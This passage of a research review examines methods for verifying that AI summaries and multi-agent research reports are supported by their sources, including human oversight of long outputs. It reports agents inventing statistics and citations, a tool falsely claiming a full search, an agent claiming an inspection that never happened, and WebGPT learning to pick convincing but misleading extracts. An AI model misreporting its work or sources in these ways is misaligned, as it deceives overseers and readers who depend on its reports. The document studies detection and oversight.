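Negations caused the largest drops. On the legal summaries, UniEval fell from 0.82 to 0.39 and MiniCheck from 0.84 to 0.40. Mujahid and colleagues count this as a weakness of the metrics, but many of the edits seem to have reversed the meaning, which should lower a good metric's score. When they checked the edits with an NLI model, it marked 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original, compared with about 5% or less for every other kind of edit. In the example they print, the claim that certain programs learn from observations became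 the claim that they do not. It may be more worrying that AlignScore hardly changed on the stories, where its average went from 0.18 to 0.20.

Wider snippets raised most scores. When Mujahid and colleagues added two neighbouring sentences on each side, AlignScore's average on the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64. SummaC's trained version rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, perhaps because it compares single sentences and so gains little from the neighbours.

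They also measured how closely each summary sentence resembled the whole source by averaging its similarity to every source sentence. Broad statements that condense a long stretch of text tend to resemble many parts of it. Metrics gave these sentences lower scores in the stories and judgments, but many metrics gave them higher scores in the computer science papers, possibly because several papers repeated the same point. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that metrics are less reliable for broad claims. That is plausible because the evidence is scattered, but without human labels, the lower scores could also mean that the broad claims had less support.

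This kind of test can show only whether a metric is consistent. A metric that gave every summary 0.7 would pass the test on all seven edits without ever detecting an error. To measure how well a metric detects errors, researchers need summaries with known errors. For a book, this requires finding people who have read it.

### Readers who already knew the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. Five models each summarised 26 books, nearly all novels, averaging 121,000 tokens. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. Readers earned $200 a book and took about 11 hours. For two of the books, a second reader agreed with the first on 91% of 115 claims (kappa 0.62).

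Readers accepted 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus and 69% to 78% of those by the other four models. The models date from early 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the reasons for rejecting claims still apply to any checker. Of 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed, 50.2% required indirect reasoning to reject, while the book directly contradicted only 36.8%. For some claims, there was no evidence a reader could quote. One reader wrote that for claims about an author's style, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

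Kim and colleagues then tested automatic judges on seven of the shorter books. Readers had marked 654 of the claims faithful and 69 unfaithful. The table shows F1 for each group:

| What the judge read | Judge | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the claim | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.5% | 16.7% |
| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 24.9% |
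| The readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.5% | 25.9% |
| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 93.2% | 38.6% |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 95.5% | 58.2% |

The high scores for faithful claims mostly reflect how common those claims were. On unfaithful claims, searching first did only a little better than flagging every claim as unfaithful, which would get an F1 of 17%. The readers' own quotations hardly helped either, because they were often short and full of pronouns, and made sense only to someone who knew the story.

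Giving Claude 3 Opus the whole book worked best, but it had to read the book again for each claim. This cost about $1,070 for 723 claims, or $1.48 per claim. Human annotation cost about $1.65 per claim, and it was that low only because the annotators had already read the books in their own time. Checking all of a book's roughly 100 claims in one reading would have cost far less, but the model might have checked each claim less carefully.

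*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) describes NoCha, a similar test built on 67 recent novels. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, and a model got credit only if it labelled both correctly. Models did much better when a single sentence could settle a pair than when they had to reason about the whole book. Models also often gave wrong explanations for correct labels, so a judge's written reasons are not good evidence that it found the right passage.

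### Do newer models still struggle with length?

The best judges of late 2026 are far ahead of Claude 3 Opus and would probably do much better on these books, but the recent evidence is less direct than FABLES. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 leading models on summarising legal cases that often exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance declined as the cases got longer, and the models were more prone to leave out key information than to invent it. The paper also introduced an agent that checks which key facts the case documents contain. Its results were competitive with those from reading everything at once or chunk by chunk, and it used at least 36% fewer tokens. The savings are encouraging, but finding the key facts in a case is a different task from deciding whether the case supports a given claim.

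Two studies of claim checking cover much shorter sources. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy was typically lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, even though the right evidence was always present. *SynClaimEval* (2025) seems to show the opposite, because two models became better checkers when trained on longer documents, up to 16,000 tokens. But the researchers shortened documents by cutting them off, which can remove the evidence. More text helps when it adds missing evidence and hurts when the evidence is already there. Neither study compares a current judge with readers' verdicts on whole books, so the improvement since FABLES remains unmeasured.

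Long outputs are also hard to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with experts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. Without a rubric or reference answer, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts 71% of the time on whether a long analysis reached the right answer, but only 33% of the time when it ranked scientific surveys by content. The experts judged quality and correctness rather than whether a source supported each claim, so these results are only indirect evidence about checking grounding.

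### Errors towards the end of long outputs

People who check a long report often start at the beginning and stop when they run out of time. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that this could give them too good an impression. They had four small models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with summaries up to 30% as long as the source. They split the summaries into atomic facts, scored each fact with an NLI model, and averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary. These are results for Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens:

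| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summarising chunks and merging them | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Llama's score drops at the end, as scores did for nearly all models and subjects, but Mistral's doesn't. Yang and colleagues found that Llama's attention to its own earlier text was much higher by the last sentence, while Mistral's stayed about the same. This fits the idea that models follow the source less closely as they write, but a comparison of two models can't establish it.

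Like SummaC, the NLI scoring can't combine evidence from several source sentences, so closing sentences that correctly draw points together may explain part of the drop. They probably don't explain all of it, because scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end.

If the scores are treated as rough rates of support, someone checking 20 facts from the last fifth of a Llama summary would expect about seven to be unsupported, compared with about five from the first fifth. An auditor who wants to find errors should check more of the ending. An auditor who wants to estimate the error rate of the whole summary should sample every part and weight each by its length. The pattern varies by model, as Mistral's results show, so a small sample from every part is a sensible start with a new model.

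### Claims that something is absent

A claim such as "the report never mentions asbestos" is the hardest to check, because no passage in the report can support it. A search can refute the claim by finding one mention, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a page that uses the word "chrysotile", a type of asbestos. Retrieval-based scoring would tend to reject the claim even if it were true, because no retrieved passage entails it.

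Invented events cause the same difficulty. One claim in FABLES was that a character called Patricia confronts June over a stolen manuscript, and the reader rejected it because Patricia never does. No page states that she doesn't, so the reader knew this only from having read the whole book.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define when finding nothing justifies the answer "no". Write S(q) for everything the question asks about and S(E) for everything the evidence covers. The evidence must be complete for S(E), and S(E) must include all of S(q). In their example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the titles in the evidence contains the phrase:

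| Evidence | Justified answer |
|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown |
| Complete index of all the conference's papers | No |
| Complete index of the main track only | Unknown |

Models from three families often answered "no" when the evidence was incomplete, especially if the text only implied that it was incomplete. Changing the prompt reduced this error in some cases but made the models answer "unknown" when "no" was justified.

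A fixed rule about silence doesn't work, because what silence shows depends on how much of the source the judge has read. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its judge to treat evidence that doesn't mention a claim as "insufficient", never as refuting it. This is sensible for a few retrieved passages. But if a judge has read a complete report and found no mention of asbestos, that supports the claim that the report never mentions it.

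Models may also be bad at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. The best model's average F1 was 71%, even though the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. By contrast, the three models tested on poems with foreign lines inserted found nearly all of the added lines. These models are now old, and comparing two texts is a better-defined task than searching one text for something that may not be there.

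Even a strong verifier can't judge a claim that something is missing from a source unless it knows how much of the source was searched. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) audited a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. Its search tool read at most the first million characters of a text, but reported "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. In one transcript, the search term first appeared 72 characters past the limit. Jeffries showed three verifier models ten false answers from such searches, and they accepted the answers all 30 times. When the tool's report stated the limit, they rejected them all 30 times. In a related test, asking the verifiers whether answers were correct, rather than supported, made no difference unless they were also given the missing facts.

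A safer procedure is to review every page. In *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a verifier can certify that something is absent from a record only after completing a review of each page and finding nothing. A positive or uncertain review blocks the certificate. Checking one claim against a 300-page report therefore takes 300 reviews. If each review has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 78% of true absences would trigger at least one, but a person can settle each alarm by reading the page. Missed mentions are more serious, because if asbestos appears only once, a single mistaken review can lead to a false certificate.

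Reviewing pages separately also fails when the evidence spans several of them. Suppose a report records a payment to a contractor on page 40 and identifies the contractor as the chairman's brother on page 200. A reviewer who sees one page at a time could wrongly conclude that the report contains no sign of a conflict of interest.

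## How can an unsupported claim be traced through an agent that works in many steps?

Agents often handle long sources by dividing up the work. In a typical deep research agent, searchers find and condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. The orchestrator may never receive the original pages. Any of these agents could have introduced an unsupported claim in the report, and a developer needs to know which one did to fix the system.

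### Why checking the final report is not enough

Comparing the report with the original sources can show that a claim lacks support, but not how the claim entered the report. It also takes a lot of work, because one report may rest on hundreds of documents. The agent can produce even more intermediate texts. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) studied a question-answering system that produced over 100,000 of them from 1,479 news articles. Checking a claim against each one separately would take a lot of work, and it would still fail when the claim combines several texts, as the 558-minute total for the *Lord of the Rings* films does.

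A claim can also change a lot from one step to the next. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through a five-step chain, where a small model at each step summarised the previous step's text. When the same model did all five steps, the share of the output made up of new, unsupported details rose from 21% after the first step to 31% after the last. With five different models, it rose from 6% to 59%. Most of that rise came at the fourth step, where Mistral 7B raised the share from 15% to 47%, so one model may explain much of the difference.

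One shortcut is to give a language model the whole log and ask where things went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 693 agent runs, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. The model had to name the earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. When the agent's mistake was in using a tool, the five commercial models averaged 11.6%.

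The researchers made the test hard by discarding every run on which four models agreed. Even human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. The models date from 2025, and a wrong answer is not the same as an unsupported one. Still, the drop on longer runs is a good reason to break the question into smaller ones.

### VeriTrail: working backwards from the report

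VeriTrail needs a record of the run in the form of a graph. Each node is a piece of text, which can be a passage of the source, an intermediate text or the final output. An arrow leads from each text to any text that a model wrote from it. Each node also has a stage, starting with stage 1 for the source. VeriTrail then works as follows:

1. Claimify extracts claims from the final output, and VeriTrail checks each one separately.
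2. VeriTrail gathers the texts that the model used to write the final output, splits them into sentences and numbers the sentences.
3. An LLM lists the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It also summarises what they contain.
4. An LLM decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it, or is inconclusive.
5. VeriTrail goes back one step in the graph and repeats the process. After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it reads only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it reads the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
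6. It stops when it has finished with the source, when it has nothing left to read, or after q verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row. The user chooses q.

A program looks up each sentence number the LLM gives and discards any that doesn't exist, so the LLM can't invent evidence. It can still pick the wrong sentences or summarise them badly. In one case, VeriTrail rejected a correct claim that Nike's apparel units in North America had declined by high single digits. The LLM had picked the right sentence but left out the heading "North America" several lines above it, so its summary mentioned only "a region".

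In the council minutes from earlier, the council closed a bridge in March for a cycle race, and inspectors found cracks during the closure. Suppose one model summarises each month's minutes (stage 2), another merges these summaries into two half-year summaries (stage 3), and a third writes the annual report (stage 4). The annual report states that the council closed the bridge because inspectors had found cracks.

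| Round | What VeriTrail reads | Evidence it selects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both half-year summaries | January–June: "Inspectors found cracks, which forced the council to close the bridge." | Fully supported |
| 2 | The monthly summaries for January to June | March: "The council closed the bridge because inspectors found cracks." | Fully supported |
| 3 | The March minutes | "The bridge will close for the cycle race." "Inspectors found cracks during the closure." | Not fully supported |

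The final verdict is "not fully supported". VeriTrail traces the error to the stage that supplied the evidence for the last "fully supported" verdict (round 2). The model that summarised the March minutes invented the link between the cracks and the closure, and the other two models repeated it. VeriTrail found this without reading the minutes for any other month.

If neither half-year summary had mentioned a reason for the closure, the first verdict would have been "not fully supported". With q = 1, VeriTrail would have stopped there and attributed the error to the step that wrote the annual report. With q = 3, it would also have checked the monthly summaries and the minutes before reaching a final verdict.

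### How accurate is VeriTrail, and what does it cost?

Metropolitansky and Larson couldn't find any collection that had both human labels and all the intermediate texts, so they made two. FABLES+ has 734 claims from new summaries of 22 of the books in FABLES. About half restated something the original readers had already accepted, and the researchers labelled the rest. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about the 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG extracts people, things and relationships from documents, writes a report on each group of related ones, and answers questions from those reports.

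In the table, the baselines compare each claim directly with the source. Costs are per claim.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy, books (%) | Balanced accuracy, news (%) | Cost, books ($) | Cost, news ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, q = 1 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, q = 3 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 1.20 | 2.12 |
| Search for 15 passages, then ask GPT-4o | 76.5 | 74.0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
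| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 69.0 | 69.4 | – | – |
| AlignScore | 67.5 | 62.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading the whole source | 60.8 | 57.6 | 0.38 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading as much as fits | 58.2 | 61.5 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 1.65 | 2.41 |

VeriTrail was the most accurate, but with GPT-4o it cost many times as much as searching first. With the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and q = 1, it cost $0.09 per claim for books and $0.14 for news, and Metropolitansky and Larson report that it still beat the baselines. VeriTrail limits its cost by skipping most of the graph. With q = 3, it read 47% of the nodes for the books and 1% of the roughly 114,000 nodes in each news graph.

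The choice of q matters more than one would guess from the balanced accuracies. For books, raising q from 1 to 3 lowered the share of unsupported claims that VeriTrail caught from 86.5% to 71%, but raised the share of its flags that were correct from 44% to 76%. For news, the same change lowered the share caught from 90% to 56%. An overseer with time to read every flag would prefer q = 1, which misses fewer unsupported claims.

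The two models that read the source directly were old or small, so the table can't show how VeriTrail compares with a current frontier model given the whole book. The news labels are also uncertain. Agreement among the five annotators was only 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha), and for 19% of the claims one of the paper's authors decided the label.

To find out why VeriTrail did better, the researchers replaced the LLM that picks the evidence with a search by similarity of meaning, but kept the backward steps. The results below are for part of each collection, with the best search setting for each method:

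| Method | Balanced accuracy, books (%) | Balanced accuracy, news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search in the source only | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| Similarity search with backward steps | 75.4 | 82.8 |
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 80.5 | 85.8 |

Working backwards therefore accounts for most of the gain on news, while the LLM's choice of evidence accounts for more of it on books. The backward steps alone lowered another measure, macro F1, on books.

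VeriTrail most often traced errors in the book summaries to stage 3 (47% of the unsupported claims it caught), where a model first merges summaries of separate passages. It most often traced errors in the news answers to the reports on groups of related people and things (41%). The researchers had no human labels for where each error began. They tested only whether different versions of VeriTrail traced errors to each stage in similar proportions, so the accuracy of the tracing is unknown.

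### Checking each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* takes a different approach. Its researchers, led by Eran Hirsch, compare each agent's output only with the text that the agent received, and assume that this text is correct. This keeps each check short, and it treats an agent as at fault only for what it added or lost. The method also covers citations, which VeriTrail ignores. For each sentence that needs a citation, it has five steps:

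1. An LLM copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the passages appear there word for word. If they don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination.
2. An LLM identifies the citations that belong to each passage.
3. The method sets aside passages without citations. If the others no longer support the sentence, the error is "uncited input reliance".
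4. An LLM identifies the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is "uncited output".
5. The method keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these don't support it, the error is "insufficient citations". Otherwise the sentence is correct.

Suppose an orchestrator writes, "The bridge closed in March for a cycle race and reopened in June." The label depends on the notes it received and the pages it cites:

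| What the notes contain | What the sentence cites | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The closure, citing page A, and the reopening, citing page B | A and B | Correct |
| The same | A | Insufficient citations |
| The same | Nothing | Uncited output |
| The closure, citing page A, and the reopening, with no citation | A | Uncited input reliance |
| Only the closure, citing page A | A | Hallucination |

Only the last error means the orchestrator made something up. An ordinary citation audit could count all four as the same failure of citation recall, although they need different fixes.

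### Which agents make the mistakes?

The researchers applied the method to three open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, using 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each task, which gave about 200 for most agents. GPT-5 mini was the judge. These are the shares of sampled outputs with an error:

| Agent | AI-Q (%) | MS-Agent (%) | TrajectoryKit (%) |
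|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copying excerpts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, summarising one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher, summarising several pages | 62.0 | – | – |
| Planner | 22.0 | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter, who drafts chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that worked from a single page made few errors, and most of those that combined pages made many. But the number of pages may not explain the whole gap between 0.9% and 62%. AI-Q's summaries come from a commercial search service, so a different model wrote them. MS-Agent passes short pages along unchanged instead of summarising them, which makes errors less likely.

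The researchers then traced the errors in the final reports, starting with sentences whose citations didn't support them. They tested the orchestrator first, and tested the agent that had supplied the supporting passages only if the orchestrator passed. In AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors (about 200 of 236) to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher agents, although the researcher agents made errors far more often.

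Tracing attributes 84.7% of errors to the orchestrator partly because it works backward and stops at the first faulty agent. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The orchestrator did make a mistake of its own in each of these cases, but some of the sentences may also contain an earlier mistake. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors.

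The other systems failed in different ways. MS-Agent's orchestrator almost always made citation errors, sometimes citing the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, all the errors arose at the orchestrator, and 95% of the errors in the final report were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. TrajectoryKit runs every agent on the same small model, while the other two systems use a stronger model as orchestrator, so model strength is a likely cause, though none of the three was tested with its models swapped.

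To check the judge, two annotators each labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports, agreeing with a kappa of 0.71, and a third settled disagreements. The method gave the same label as the annotators 76% of the time (kappa 0.62) and agreed with them on the supporting input sentences 75% of the time. All 50 sentences came from final reports, so nobody checked the judge on the output of AI-Q's researchers and searchers, where it found high error rates.

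The diagnosis suggested two simple fixes for AI-Q. One gives the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes, and the other adds an instruction not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the excerpts and 69.6% with the instruction, while citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and 91.0%, respectively. The quality of the reports did not clearly change. The gains in recall are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. However, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the errors traced after the instruction was added, as it should if the instruction works as intended.

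### When the input was already wrong

Checking an agent's output against its inputs can't detect an error that was already in those inputs. In one AI-Q run, the search service's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with civilian users, but none of the pages it had retrieved included this claim. The researcher agent repeated it and cited the URLs of real articles, and the orchestrator put a shorter version in the report. Both passed the check because they had represented their inputs correctly, and only checking the search summary against the retrieved pages revealed the error.

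Rewording can make an inherited error harder to spot. In another run, a researcher invented detailed commands for scheduling changes to a computing cluster and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator kept the citation but turned the commands into a vague recommendation, which a reader is less likely to question.

Someone therefore has to follow the chain all the way back, and the judge can err at every step. If each local verdict were right 76% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all three verdicts in the Space Force chain would be right only about 44% of the time. In VeriTrail, a wrong "fully supported" verdict may also send the search down the wrong branch, because the next round is restricted to the texts behind the evidence for that verdict. A wrong "not fully supported" verdict ends the search at once if q = 1, but a higher q gives VeriTrail a chance to recover.

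Another difference is that VeriTrail tests the same claim in every round, while the agent-by-agent method moves from the report's sentence to the sentence in the notes that supports it, and then tests that whole sentence. If that sentence also contains an invented detail that the orchestrator never used, the method could attribute to the researcher an error that isn't in the report.

VeriTrail and the agent-by-agent method both need detailed logs. VeriTrail needs every intermediate text and a record of which texts went into it. The agent-by-agent method needs each agent's inputs and outputs, and the researchers had to write separate software to extract them from each system. In AI-Q, for example, agents leave files for one another, so the software has to work out which agent last wrote each file that the orchestrator reads. TrajectoryKit doesn't keep the original pages behind its search excerpts,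 so the researchers couldn't check those excerpts.

Some errors can be found only by checking the history of the run. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers agents in industrial workflows, distinguishes claims that contradict the data at a single step from claims about earlier events that never happened. If an agent writes that it has completed an inspection, the sentence may look reasonable beside the inspection data, so an auditor has to search the log to find that no inspection took place.

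Unsupported claims would be easier to trace if logs were better organised. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording each claim as a separate item with a link to its evidence. In its example, an agent claims that a new method raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller improvement or none. A reviewer can list the unsupported claims, follow the link from this one to the experiment log, and see the mismatch without reading every model call.

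### Did a tool return it, or did the model infer it?

A report can also mix what a tool returned with what the model concluded from it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that reports "Alice sent you 3 emails", which comes directly from the search tool, and "Alice seems stressed about the project", which is the model's interpretation. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" doesn't suit the second statement, which may be a reasonable inference even though it doesn't appear in any email.

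Basu's system, NabaOS, has the model label each claim as direct tool output, an inference, a comparison, a statement from an outside source, a claim that something is absent, or ungrounded. The software that runs the tools writes a receipt for every call, recording the tool's name, the number of results and key facts such as the sender. It signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one. If the model reports five emails but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

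In a test of 1,800 cases, 1,200 of them with a deliberately inserted error, NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Receipts are designed to expose these kinds of errors. For an inference, the system confirms only that the evidence exists, so "Alice seems stressed" would pass if Alice had sent any emails. For a claim of absence, it confirms only that the search returned nothing, and a search can miss material that exists. The system also relies on the model to supply the labels, which Claude did about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. It treats unlabelled answers as ungrounded.

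A label can still be attached to the wrong evidence. *TRACER* (2026) requires an agent to link each claim to a particular tool result and state how the result supports it. In one failure it describes, an agent cites a retrieved passage when it relied on an earlier description of an image. A receipt would prove that the retrieval took place, but not that the agent used the passage.

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, uses the distinction to calculate a score. Each claim has a weight between 0 and 1 according to its type, with observations weighted more heavily than inferences. The score is

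S = (W_G + W_K) / (W_G + W_U + ρW_X + W_K)

Here W_G is the total weight of the supported claims, W_K of compatible claims that add another perspective, W_U of unsupported claims and W_X of contradicted ones. The tests used ρ = 0.5. A score of at least 0.80 releases the report, a score from 0.65 up to 0.80 sends it back for rewriting, and a lower score triggers a new investigation.

One problem with the formula is that giving inferences a lower weight reduces the penalty for an unsupported guess. Suppose an observation has a weight of 1 and an inference 0.5. A report with one supported observation and one unsupported inference scores 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, but it would score only 0.50 if both types had equal weight. If the evidence contradicts the inference, the score rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80, and the system releases the report. There is also little evidence that the weights help. Kamelhar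 tested the system on short claims about Wikipedia instead of agents' logs, and in the runs that scored one claim at a time, equal weights gave the same results.

Labels are most useful if they stay with a claim as it passes between agents. Cao and Dou repeated their five-step experiment with each claim's support status, source, evidence and history attached. When the same model did every step, over 96% of outputs kept the original meaning throughout, compared with 63% after five steps without the labels. But these agents had only one claim to pass on and could copy it. An agent that merges ten notes into a paragraph has to decide which labels apply to each new sentence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agents, describes this kind of tracking over long runs as an open problem.

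Even in the simple experiment, the agents returned the attached record complete and unchanged only 84% to 94% of the time at each step. If those failures were independent, about 60% of claims would keep their records intact through all five steps. Having the software store the record, as NabaOS does with its receipts, would be safer than relying on each model to copy it.

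## How can people oversee an agent whose sources they have no time to read?

Logs can show where an unsupported claim entered a report, but only after somebody has noticed the claim. A person who commissions a report based on hundreds of documents will read few of them, and may have only an hour for the report itself. Researchers call the general problem of supervising work that takes too much time or expertise to evaluate directly scalable oversight. For grounding, the practical problem is choosing the few passages a person should read and knowing how far to trust that person's verdict.

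### Early experiments

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels in stages. The model summarised short sections, then batches of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Labellers compared each summary only with the section or batch of summaries it was made from, so they could give feedback without reading the book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read it would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

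Summaries that looked good at each step didn't produce a good summary of the book. When labellers read 40 new books in full and scored the final summaries out of 7, just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6. On average, the final summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. Some errors also couldn't be detected at the step where they arose. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the model took this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but a labeller who saw only that passage could not have known.

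In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a model searched the web and collected extracts to support its answers. Raters could judge an answer against a few extracts instead of researching the subject themselves. They preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. But raters found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations, which usually came from careless paraphrasing or combining sources badly. The training also rewarded the model for choosing extracts that raters would find convincing, even if those extracts misrepresented the evidence as a whole.

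GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, narrowed the rater's task further. The model, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), supported each answer with one quotation, which software could force to match the source word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions asking for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the rates rose to about 90% and 80%.

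The raters judged the quotation and the page's title, so they could miss a quotation taken out of context. A quotation can also support an answer that is literally false. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On a set of questions designed to attract false answers, 59% of its answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative. A single quotation can rarely support a claim of absence, such as Menick and colleagues' example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher".

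### Choosing the evidence before writing

These systems left the rater to judge whether the evidence fitted the answer. *Attribute First, then Generate* builds the link between them into the writing process:

1. The model copies relevant passages from the source, and a program discards any that it can't find there.
2. The model groups the passages, with one group for each planned sentence.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group.

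Each sentence then comes with a short list of the passages it was supposed to use. In the version that people evaluated, the model did the grouping and writing in a single call. They compared it with a system that cited whole documents:

| Task | Citations | Sentences fully supported | Time to check an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several documents | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
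| Summaries of several documents | Selected passages | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Selected passages | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Checking took about half as long, but one summary sentence in five went beyond its passages. In about 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences, the passages supported part of the content, and the rest was often in the same or a neighbouring sentence of the source. This could happen because the model still had access to the surrounding text while writing. The mapping therefore records which passages the model was told to use, and is not a gold mapping of what it used. Reviewers can still use it to decide where to look first, and can read the surrounding paragraph if they find a gap.

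### Are experts better at settling disputes than at checking alone?

All these methods assume that people judge correctly when shown the right evidence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on deep research reports. The participants were PhD students who had published in the areas they would check, including public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions for deep research agents to answer, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

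The experts did more than check grounding, because they compared claims with the published literature as well as the cited sources. Huang and colleagues hid test items with known answers among the claims. They made the unsupported items by changing real sentences from the reports to imitate agents' mistakes, such as citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. They then only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. For the supported items, they chose narrow, cited claims, such as specific statistics, and both a language model and a person confirmed that the cited source supported them. When the experts later saw how the items had been made, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

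Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 test items correctly (60.8%). They would have scored 84% by rejecting every item, because 120 of the items were unsupported. If answers were scored only on whether the expert accepted or rejected the item, the experts must have accepted at least 33 of the inserted errors.

The experts then went through three rounds of a procedure called Audit-then-Score. In each round, an AI agent checked the same claims. Wherever it disagreed with the current label, it submitted a verdict with evidence, and the expert decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. The agents improved from round to round:

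| Round | What the expert did | Test items right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checked the claims alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audited a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Audited a specialised checking agent running on GPT-4.1 | about 86% |
| 3 | Audited the same specialised agent running on GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The gain could come from the auditing, from better agents, or from experts seeing the same claims again. A breakdown of the test items, whose totals match round 1, helps separate these:

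| Before the audit | Share of items | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 44.8% | All still right |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 28.0% | Expert corrected four-fifths of them |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 16.1% | Expert kept the right answer on about five-sixths |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | None corrected |

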